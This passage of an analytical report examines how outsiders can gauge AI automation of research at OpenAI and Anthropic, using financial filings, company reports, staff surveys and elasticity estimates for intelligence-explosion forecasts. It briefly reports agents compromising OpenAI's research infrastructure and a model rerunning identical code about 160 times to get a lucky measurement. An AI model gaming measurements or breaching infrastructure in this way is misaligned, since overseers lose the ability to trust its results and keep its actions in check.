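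Some of the frankest discussions of research strategy became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Musk accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. His lawyers filed emails from OpenAI's early years that seemed to support this, while OpenAI published others in which Musk had accepted the need for a for-profit company or sought control of it. Both sides chose from the same correspondence, so a reader who saw only one selection could easily have misjudged what each side had wanted.

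Some of the emails also show how OpenAI's leaders thought about compute. In 2017 they told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that running many experiments in parallel was much less useful. Outsiders could not have inferred this judgment from the company's papers or job advertisements at the time. But the lawsuit is about money and control, so the released emails mention research mostly where it affects how much funding OpenAI needed. They are a poor guide to how much attention the company gave to cheaper work, including much of its safety research.

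The emails were also about seven years old when the public saw them in 2024, and some beliefs in them had turned out to be wrong. OpenAI's leaders had expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, but the company closed its robotics team in 2021 and was advertising seven robotics jobs in March 2026.

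## What do company accounts show about spending on staff and computing?

A company's accounts record what it paid for. Accounting rules limit what the company can leave out, and outside auditors check the annual figures. This makes accounts the best public source for the capital share, which is one possible sign of automation.

### The capital share

Chan and colleagues give this formula for the capital share:

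Capital share = research compute costs ÷ total research spending × 100

Research spending includes compute, labor and other costs, such as data. If AI takes over work from people, spending should shift from pay to compute. The invented company spent $2 billion on research compute and employed 540 researchers at $1 million each. Ignoring other costs, its capital share, the share of spending that goes to compute, was 79%. If it replaced half the researchers with AI agents and spent their pay on compute for the agents, the share would rise to 89%.

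The share would also rise, to 85%, if the company kept all its researchers and spent another $1 billion on a larger training run. A 50% rise in chip prices would have the same effect. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities, as well as wasted compute. They suggest checking what the extra compute is for, because more spending on agents that work for the company's own staff is better evidence of automation than more spending on training.

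The capital share can also stay almost the same while the work changes a lot. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. If all 540 researchers at the invented company used $600 a day for 250 working days, the total would be $81 million, and the capital share would rise by less than one percentage point. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October that this kind of use at OpenAI had recently been doubling roughly every month. After four more doublings, the company would be spending $1.3 billion on agents and its capital share would be 86%, even if it kept all its staff.

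Rising pay has the opposite effect. If the company's share price rose and each researcher's pay doubled to $2 million, the capital share would fall from 79% to 65%. An analyst might mistake the higher pay for a sign that people were doing more of the work.

### What a stock exchange listing adds

A private US company generally doesn't have to publish its accounts. Before selling shares to the public, it must register the shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Its prospectus must include audited annual accounts and describe the main risks to the business. Investors can sue if the prospectus is misleading. After listing, the company must publish results every quarter, so outsiders can follow changes over time.

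Anthropic released the information in stages. It announced on June 1, 2026 that it had privately submitted a draft, and the public saw the first version on October 26. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left the price and number of shares blank. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results, and another on November 17 set the offering at 825 million shares.

Disclosure rules for listed companies exist to protect investors, and they don't require a company to say how much compute its researchers use. Google has been listed since 2004, but its parent company's accounts don't reveal Google DeepMind's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that DeepMind had compute equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind,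 cloud customers and other uses. Listed companies' accounts therefore reveal much more about a company that does little except develop and sell AI.

### MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic in 2025

Two such companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In February, Epoch AI broke down their spending from their prospectuses and estimated Anthropic's spending from articles in The Information. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

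| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 | Anthropic, all of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 | 4,500 |
| Research compute | 142 | 183 | 4,100 |
| Compute for serving customers | 38 | 9 | 2,700 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 | 2,900, including other costs |
| Other | 86 | 48 | Not separated from staff |
| Total spending | 314 | 312 | 9,700 |

The accounts cover different periods, so the amounts aren't directly comparable. Z.ai spent about $30 million a month on research compute and MiniMax about $16 million. Percentages are easier to compare, but the table doesn't give total research spending, which is needed to calculate the capital share. The staff row covers all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, and the "other" row mixes research costs with costs such as marketing.

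An analyst can still work out limits on the capital share. If all the staff did research and none of the other costs were for research, MiniMax's capital share would be 142 ÷ (142 + 48), or about 75%. If all the other costs were for research too, it would be 142 ÷ (142 + 48 + 86), or about 51%. The same calculations for Z.ai give 72% and 60%. Only the second calculation is possible for Anthropic, and it gives 4,100 ÷ (4,100 + 2,900), or about 59%.

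The lower figures are minimums if the compute figures are right, because they count every cost except serving customers as research. The true shares could exceed the higher figures. If only half of MiniMax's staff costs were for research, and it had no other research costs, its capital share would be 86%. Its true share is probably well above 51%, because it sells mostly to consumers and a good part of its other costs may be advertising.

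Anthropic's 59% is much less certain than the minimums for the two Chinese companies. Epoch AI started from a projected 2025 loss of $5.2 billion and revenue of $4.5 billion, which imply spending of $9.7 billion. It subtracted $4.1 billion for training models, which it treated as all of Anthropic's research compute. A reported gross margin of 40% meant serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, and Epoch AI assumed all of this was compute. That left $2.9 billion for everything else, including staff.

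Any mistake in these steps changes the remainder. The reported loss was EBITDA, which leaves out depreciation, and companies often quote a version that also leaves out share-based pay. Epoch AI meant to include share-based pay, but if the reported loss excluded, say, $2 billion of it, the minimum would fall from 59% to 46%. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

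Anthropic's own filings have since replaced some of these estimates. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research company, reports that Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and $18.808 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $4.381 billion in the same months of 2025. In November, Epoch AI compared the third-quarter figure with the $433 million Anthropic spent in all of 2023. It estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold.

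The filings also help check Epoch AI's 2025 compute figures for Anthropic, which add up to $6.8 billion across two rows. Anthropic spent $4.381 billion in the first nine months, so that total requires about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025, which leaves about $2.0 billion for the third quarter. Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute spending implies about $3.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's press-based total was probably about right, because a fourth quarter of $2.4 billion fits between those two figures.

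The compute and infrastructure line combines spending on research with spending on serving customers. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute spending was 4.3 times as high. Much of the extra compute may have gone to serving customers, so the increase in compute spending is weak evidence about spending on research.

Prices also explain part of the increase. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute came from short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than long-term ones. That is about half of the quarter's compute spending. If the short-term compute cost, say, 50% more than it would have under long-term contracts, all of the quarter's compute would have cost $8.2 billion at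 long-term prices. An analyst who ignored the price difference would overstate the amount of compute by about a fifth.

An analyst also needs total research spending to calculate the capital share. The trade publication R&D World puts Anthropic's at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. In the same period, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, and its total operating expenses were $16.979 billion. Research and compute spending add up to more than total operating expenses, so at least $1.7 billion of compute must also be counted as research. Research compute was therefore between $1.7 billion and $8.945 billion, and the capital share was between 18% and 92%.

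Staff costs can narrow this range, with some assumptions. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employees in the third quarter. It had fewer employees in the first half of the year, so it probably spent less than $3.4 billion on them in those two quarters. Even if they all did research, at least $6.3 billion of research spending went to other things. If that was all compute, the capital share was at least 65%.

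But this would leave only $2.6 billion of compute for serving customers, or 16 cents for every dollar of revenue, compared with 60 cents in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Anthropic may have become that much more efficient. Its research spending may also have included large costs other than staff and compute, or the $1.7 billion may have left out some pay. The published totals don't show which explanation is correct, so 65% is not a reliable minimum.

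### Share-based pay and other complications

Anthropic's share-based pay can be estimated from its profit figures. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes share-based pay and charges for charitable donations. On revenue of $16.956 billion, that margin gives an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, so the excluded costs were about $3.1 billion. Donation charges made up $2.0 billion of that, leaving about $1.1 billion for share-based pay. If the $1.7 billion employee bill includes share-based pay, shares made up about two thirds of it, a similar proportion to that at OpenAI's British subsidiary.

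The donation charges come from a program in which Anthropic matches what its employees give to charity. An analyst could reasonably count these charges as a staff benefit or as a separate gift by the company. Counting them as a staff benefit would add $2.0 billion to an employee bill of $1.7 billion, more than doubling the apparent cost of labor.

Sales through cloud companies also distort comparisons. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts everything these customers pay as revenue and records the cloud company's portion as a sales and marketing cost. If a customer paid $100 and the cloud company kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while a company that counted only its own portion would report $80 of revenue and no such expense. The second company would seem to spend a larger share of its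 budget on compute, even if the two businesses were identical.

For these reasons, compute's share of all spending is a poor substitute for the capital share. Epoch AI estimates that compute was 70% of Anthropic's total spending in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 56%. The donation charges alone account for about half of the fall, and sales commissions may account for some of the rest, so the fall does not necessarily mean that Anthropic had become less automated and more reliant on people.

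The largest figures in the prospectus are the least useful for measuring research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, notes that $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half was an accounting charge. Anthropic recorded the charge because notes it had issued, which can turn into shares, had risen in value. Epoch AI left such changes in value out of its figures for MiniMax and Z.ai.

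Anthropic has also signed contracts for about $895.4 billion in future spending, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half of this falls due between 2031 and 2045. The $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026 is more useful to forecasters. It's about 1.8 times the yearly rate of compute spending in the third quarter, so Anthropic was planning for rapid growth to continue. The contracts don't show how much of the new compute will go to research.

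The prospectus also covers automation outside the accounts, because companies must warn investors about important risks. Rijo found that the November 2 amendment added a warning based on Anthropic's internal estimates and its expectations for future models. Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" reach the threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This is more direct evidence about AI research than the spending figures, but it's a prediction, and Anthropic didn't include the estimates behind it. Companies also have a legal reason to mention risks that may never materialize, since investors could sue over an omitted risk that did.

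### How accurate the earlier press reports were

Before October, outsiders relied on figures that investors and other insiders gave to reporters. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* collected several of these. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted Bloomberg's third-quarter figures a few days before Anthropic filed its own.

| | Press reports | Anthropic's filings |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.585 billion |
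| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.731 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion (projected) | $11.555 billion |
| Operating profit, second quarter of 2026 | $559 million (projected) | $974 million |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $16.956 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | 11% | 15% |

All the revenue figures were within 6% of the filed ones, but the projected profit for the second quarter was 43% too low. Profit is the difference between two much larger numbers, so small errors in revenue and spending can produce a large error in profit. The second-quarter projection implied spending of about $10.3 billion, only 2% below the real figure.

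Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's staff and other costs in 2025 has the same weakness, because it's also the difference between large numbers. If total spending was 5% higher than Epoch AI thought, and the compute figures were correct, staff and other costs were 17% higher. The minimum capital share would then fall from 59% to 55%.

Auditors have checked only some of the filed figures. A prospectus must contain audited accounts for full years, but Anthropic's results for 2026 are unaudited. The comparison for 2025 is therefore the most reliable in the table.

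OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public without a filing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, credits the writer Ed Zitron with obtaining them and the Financial Times with verifying them. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of the costs, or about $17 billion, paid to Microsoft. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 is about the same, at a third of the roughly $50 billion planned for 2026. But Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI buys compute from other companies, so an analyst can't treat the payments to Microsoft as compute spending.

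### What companies can remove from contracts

Knowing the price of compute would help analysts tell whether higher spending meant more chips or only more expensive ones. Supply contracts contain this information, and some become public because the US SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company to file its material contracts with its prospectus. Ordinary supply contracts are exempt unless the business substantially depends on them, as an AI company might depend on a cloud provider.

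The company can black out a term if it treats that kind of information as private or confidential and the term is not material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor wouldn't consider it important. Since 2019, companies have been able to do this without asking the SEC first. They must mark every gap, and SEC staff can ask to see the missing text and challenge the decision.

Information can qualify for trade secret protection however important it is, but the SEC's rule doesn't let a company black out a term that matters to investors just because competitors would like to see it. A company could probably black out the hourly price of a chip, a discount or a delivery schedule, but not the existence of a commitment large enough to threaten its finances. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud.

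However, it is hard to estimate the amount of compute from the total without knowing the price. Anthropic could buy twice as many chip-hours with $121.3 billion at $2 an hour as at $4. The type of chip also matters, because newer chips do more work per hour.

A company has less control over its suppliers' disclosures than over its own. According to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, three compute deals account for almost all of Anthropic's costs. The largest is with Amazon, and either Anthropic or the other party has disclosed each deal. An analyst might be able to work out most of a company's compute spending from several suppliers' filings, but not how the company uses the compute.

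### Staff pay within each expense line

A new accounting standard, ASU 2024-03, will require public companies to disclose more about their staff costs. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, issued it in November 2024. It applies to annual accounts for financial years that begin after December 15, 2026, and to interim accounts for financial years that begin after December 15, 2027. A company whose financial year matches the calendar year will first have to provide the new figures in its 2027 annual accounts, published in early 2028, and then in its quarterly accounts from the first quarter of 2028.

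A company will have to state how much of each relevant expense line in its income statement comes from certain costs, such as employee compensation (including share-based pay) and depreciation. For most of the remaining costs, it will only have to give a description in words.

Suppose the invented company reports $2.7 billion of research spending, made up of $2 billion for compute, $540 million for staff and $160 million for other costs. Today it could publish only the $2.7 billion total. Under the new standard it would also have to publish the $540 million, and an analyst could work out that the capital share was at most 80%. The true share is 74%. If the company also described compute as by far the largest remaining cost, the analyst would know that the share was not far below 80%.

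This works only if the income statement has a line for research. If a company instead has a single line for compute and infrastructure, the standard will show the pay of staff included in that line, such as people who run data centers, but not necessarily the pay of researchers. Anthropic's $9.74 billion for research overlaps with its compute and infrastructure line, so the two can't be separate lines in the same statement. The standard may therefore help less with Anthropic than with a company that groups its costs by purpose.

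The standard also covers only employees. If a company pays an agency for people who write and grade training examples, that cost will fall into the remainder along with rented compute. An analyst who assumed that the remainder was all compute would count the agency's fees as compute spending, and would see no change if AI replaced those workers at the same cost.

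## What do companies publish about their own research, and can it be checked?

When a company reports on how its own researchers use AI, it decides what to count, whom to include and which results to publish. Unlike its annual accounts, these reports don't have to follow accounting rules or pass an audit. Outsiders still need them, because the accounts don't show how often an AI agent finished a researcher's task.

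### OpenAI's report on its researchers

OpenAI published its report on research acceleration on September 6, 2026. Fortune (2026) called it unusually detailed and noted that it appeared under the company's name, with no individual author. The report put daily AI use at more than $600 for the median researcher and more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile.

The report's 3.1 AI workdays for every human workday equal 24.8 hours, assuming eight-hour workdays, or about one agent running day and night for each person at work. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than people's total working time. Running time is a poor measure of output, though, because an agent that spends ten hours on a bad idea adds more running time than one that fixes a serious bug in ten minutes.

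OpenAI therefore also tried to measure how often agents succeeded. An AI classifier reviewed tasks that researchers had delegated to agents, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long each would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed human intervention at least once.

These results are probably the most informative in the report because they are about finished work, but they leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may be the harder ones. It's easier to tell whether a bug is gone than whether an analysis is right. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so success rates would rise if they simply learned which tasks suit agents.

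In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its compute had also grown a lot, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. Some experiments are also worthless but still raise the count. Anthropic describes one case in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's tests and risks. After optimizing some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement.

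Some of OpenAI's evidence is harder to inflate because it tracks how often researchers ask colleagues for help, which they are unlikely to stop doing just to improve a statistic. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. Several teams had fewer visitors at their office hours for fixing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. These declines don't show how much faster research became.

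OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and they cover most but not all of its researchers' use of coding agents. The company doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these figures, because the tasks that AI can't do will take up more of researchers' effort and compute may become scarcer. It plans to publish more while protecting security and proprietary information, but it doesn't list what it has withheld for those reasons.

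### What the missing headcount prevents

The report doesn't state how many researchers OpenAI has, so outsiders can't calculate how much AI they use in total. They can calculate a minimum for the average researcher. Suppose half the researchers used no AI, the next 40% used exactly $600 a day and the top 10% used exactly $7,000. The average would then be:

0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000 = $940 a day

The true average must be higher, but the percentiles don't show by how much. If the lower half all used $600 and the upper half all used $7,000, the average would be $3,800. It could be even higher, because some people use far more than $7,000. In an earlier report on its coding agent Codex, OpenAI found that by June, staff at the 99th percentile of users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, using several agents at once.

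With 500 researchers, the minimum total would be $470,000 a day, and with 2,000 it would be $1.88 million. Both headcounts are hypothetical, but neither is unreasonable for a company of OpenAI's size, especially given how broadly it defines a researcher. If 2,000 researchers averaged $3,800 a day each, the total would be $7.6 million, about 16 times the lowest figure. That range is too wide for a useful estimate of the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to these agents.

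Without a headcount, outsiders also can't tell whether the median changed because different people were counted. If OpenAI moved 200 people who rarely use agents out of the research organization, the median would rise even if nobody changed how they worked.

The dollar amounts are also list prices, which normally include a profit. If running the models cost OpenAI, say, 60% of the list price, $940 of use would cost it $564. Press reports can omit this distinction, as ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* did when it described researchers as spending these sums.

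List prices also change. ITPro cites an index in which the price of a million tokens fell from more than $2 in June to 99 cents in early September. If OpenAI's prices had fallen by half, a researcher whose use stayed at $150 a day would have been using twice as many tokens. If she had moved to a more expensive model, the same $150 would have covered fewer tokens.

In October, Epoch AI found that this use was doubling roughly every month. It based this finding on breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change partway through the data. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, OpenAI's chart shows that the median researcher's use reached about $150 a day by June, barely rose into July, and then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

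If Willison is right, part of the summer's growth was a single jump that may not happen again until the next major model. Still, the rise from $14 in late March to $600 in mid-August is 5.4 doublings in about four and a half months. Monthly doubling therefore describes the whole period fairly well, but it is a risky basis for predicting any particular month.

Readers can use percentages published by OpenAI to work out how it divided some of its compute between models. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, compute for Astra-class work fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the other models had about 2.9 times as much compute as the Astra class beforehand, so the Astra class had about a quarter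 of the total for these workloads. Chan and colleagues rate the division of compute as highly sensitive, but this share is probably not much use to a rival that doesn't know the total.

### Anthropic's fourfold figure

Anthropic has relied heavily on asking its staff what AI can do, because its models now get the top score on most of its automated tests. Its survey about Claude Opus 4.6, which METR judged to be weak evidence, covered only 16 people.

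Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. In the April 2026 system card, it reported that answers varied widely, with a geometric mean (an average that gives less weight to very large answers) of about 4x. Anthropic argued that its overall progress had sped up by less than 2x, because research also needs compute to test ideas. That mattered because a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI would cross a threshold in the company's safety policy.

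Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that the system card didn't give the survey question or explain how carefully people had answered it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists several things the answers could mean. One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Another is "serial labor acceleration", which is how much faster everyone would have to work without AI to be as useful to the company as they are now with it.

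The productivity gain a researcher reports can differ a lot from the increase in the value of her work. Suppose she spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on important work that would have taken 60 hours without AI. She spends the other ten making charts and dashboards that would have taken 100, but that she wouldn't have bothered to make. All this work would have taken 160 hours without AI, so she could honestly report a fourfold gain. But the important work alone would have taken only 1.5 weeks, and the dashboards may have added very little value.

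Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that serial labor acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55. It thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. It estimated that if the true figure were 4, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, which is not far below the threshold.

The two organizations also disagree about how much more productive researchers would have to be for progress to double. Redwood Research put it at a factor of about 5.3, while Anthropic thought it would be about 40, or roughly ten times the gain it had observed. They may have been measuring different things, but readers can't tell from the system card.

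Anthropic later published more details of the survey in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. The card also included other staff answers about Mythos Preview. According to Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most respondents didn't expect the model to fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but they gave it nearly even odds of handling vague, week-long tasks.

Anthropic had been more open about its methods before. When it studied how its employees used Claude in 2025, it published detailed findings, methods and caveats. It also released the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, so readers could see the questions and disagree with them. One question offered answers such as getting 20 to 40% more done in the same time.

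Even a well-worded survey measures what people believe. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, most of them outside the frontier AI companies. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

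METR suggests that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge more accurately than people rating themselves. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points.

A new trial could in principle settle the matter, but trials have become harder to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that more developers were unwilling to do half their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed had also held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Its trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI might help most. Frontier AI companies could order their own staff to take part, but would lose valuable research time.

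### Lines of code

Anthropic's figures on code give outsiders another way to estimate the gain. Thomas Kwa of METR tried this with the eightfold rise in code per contributor. The simplest model that Kwa (2026) used was:

Gain in a researcher's output = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the gain is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with coding and that a line of code is worth as much as before. Kwa also varied how easily extra code can make up for less of other work, and most results were close to 2.8.

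The result depends more on what the extra code is worth. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers with access to AI wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines per task, though this estimate was very uncertain. If the same were true at Anthropic, the increase in code after adjusting for this would be about 4.4-fold, and the gain in output only about 2.1-fold. Staff may also write programs they barely need because writing them has become easy. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, and others at METR disagreed with it.

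Anthropic could probably narrow this down with internal data on how its researchers divide their time and what AI-written code adds. It could also publish the number of contributors. Its chart counts anyone who has added code in the past twelve months as a contributor, so if salespeople began writing small programs with Claude, they could lower the average per contributor even while the engineers sped up.

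Anthropic claims that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. This figure is easy to misread too, because it doesn't show who decided what to build. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, could give the impression that Claude is mostly building itself.

### Why companies choose these figures

OpenAI's headline figures mostly measure activity, which makes a company look advanced. Its report doesn't include how much time people spend checking agents' work, or how often work that seemed successful later turned out to be wrong. OpenAI had also promised an "automated research intern" by September. It decided what counted as one, chose the measurements, and announced in the first week of that month that it had succeeded.

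But companies also publish some unflattering facts. OpenAI disclosed that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and that it had paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic described a tutorial by Mythos Preview in which the user kept finding errors after twice asking for a fact-check.

A model's failures may embarrass a company in front of customers but help it with regulators. Anthropic presented such failures as evidence that the model couldn't replace its researchers and so had not crossed the threshold in its safety policy. A company that wants to sell shares has an incentive to exaggerate how much AI speeds up its work, but also to play down automation if more of it would bring stricter rules.

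Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold gain in productivity may appeal to investors, and its estimate that progress has sped up less than twofold may reassure regulators. Both could be true, so this is not evidence of dishonesty. But the company's checks were partly one-sided. When staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions, Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. This process would probably have missed cases where someone underrated the model's contribution, and Anthropic acknowledges that its focus on positive claims could have biased the result.

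Anthropic's explanation for its recent progress is even harder to check. It combined many benchmarks into one score and found that its models were improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the data. The company attributes this to human research, citing interviews in which the people responsible said they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave some outside reviewers more information, but other readers have to take the explanation on trust. Anthropic also redacted parts of its risk report on the same model, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of misuse.

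OpenAI responds to complaints about imperfect data by saying that the field is new, and that publishing early results along with their methods will inform the public and help companies agree on standards. This is a good reason to publish uncertain figures. If OpenAI had waited for a reliable measure of research progress, outsiders still wouldn't know how quickly its researchers had adopted agents.

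Confidentiality is a much weaker reason to leave out details that a company could publish with little harm. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the wording of a survey question, and Anthropic published more about its survey after the criticism. OpenAI may have better reasons to keep its headcount private, but it could still publish the average use per researcher. Outsiders would then know whether it was closer to $940 or $3,800, but they still couldn't work out total use.

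## How much do the missing data change estimates of AI progress?

Errors in headcount, pay and compute distort estimates most when a calculation combines them. One such calculation addresses whether limited compute would still hold back progress if AI supplied abundant research labor, a central question in forecasts of an intelligence explosion. If a company's AI systems suddenly did the work of a million researchers, the company would still have about as many chips as it had the month before. The new researchers might make much better use of those chips, or they might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

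### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. They estimate it from how companies respond to prices. If researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy much more compute per researcher. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep roughly the same mix and pay the higher price. The elasticity compares the response with the change in prices:

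Elasticity = change in log(compute ÷ researchers) ÷ change in log(wage ÷ price of compute)

The logarithms make every doubling count equally, whatever the starting level. The inputs replace each other easily if the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, but not if it is below 1. If it is exactly 1, compute's share of spending stays the same when prices change.

A standard formula turns the elasticity into a forecast. With compute and labor both measured relative to today's amounts, it is:

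Research effort = (s × compute^ρ + (1 − s) × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

Here s is compute's current share of research spending. Suppose s is one half, compute stays fixed and labor becomes unlimited. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can at most double. With an elasticity of about 0.83, the limit is roughly 30 times today's effort, which matches the figure in Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* With an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no limit. If compute were two thirds of spending, the two limits would fall to 1.5 and about 8 times today's effort, so an analyst also needs a good estimate of that share.

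Davidson quotes Epoch AI researchers who knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to provide one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu studied DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25. Whitfill and Wu assembled their figures from other sources because no company had published all the ones they needed.

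| Quantity | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Total headcount from PitchBook, a business data vendor | Researchers stay the same share of all staff |
| Wages | Staff costs in DeepMind's accounts (2014–2023) and OpenAI's (2016–2018); otherwise job advertisements, visa data, pay websites and news reports | Salary is always 40% of total pay |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up for each year | A company with no major release used as much as the year before |
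| Research compute | One third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending | The ratio is the same at every company in every year |
| Price of compute | Rental prices of the chips each company probably used | Renting costs about as much as owning |

As with profile counts, an error in these figures does harm only if its relative size changes over time. For example, a nonprofit has no shares to give its staff, so salary almost certainly became a smaller part of pay at OpenAI after it created a for-profit company in 2019.

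When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute in operations, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labor and compute can easily replace each other. From the same data, they estimated −0.10 when they instead assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the newest models, so each experiment needs more compute as models grow. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

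The same spending history can support opposite conclusions about how easily compute replaces researchers. Suppose the price of an operation falls by 90%, the newest models use 1,000 times as many operations, and wages rise tenfold. Researchers become 100 times as expensive relative to operations. But a full-size experiment now costs 100 times as much, so researchers become ten times cheaper relative to experiments. Suppose the company also spends a growing share of its research budget on compute. If compute is measured in operations, this suggests easy substitution, because the company shifted its spending toward the input that became relatively cheaper. But experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, so measuring compute in experiments suggests that the company couldn't do without them.

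Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. They have better data for the calculation in operations, but accounting for the size of the newest models changes its elasticity drastically, which shouldn't happen if the calculation is right. The calculation in experiments depends heavily on the assumed one-third ratio, under which a company can run the same number of full-size experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, but this can't show how the ratio changed between 2014 and 2024.

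Other research gives some support to the experiments version. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. But researchers often learn from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one large experiment. A constant advantage of this kind wouldn't affect the estimated elasticity. But if AI researchers became better than people at learning from small tests, estimates from past data would overstate how much compute will limit progress.

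Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different data. When they used only the years from 2020, the elasticity in operations fell from 2.58 to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones. That is true of the experiments version, which stayed near or below zero throughout, but in the operations version the different compute price moved the estimate from above the threshold of 1 to below it.

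The threshold matters so much to them because of their model of an intelligence explosion:

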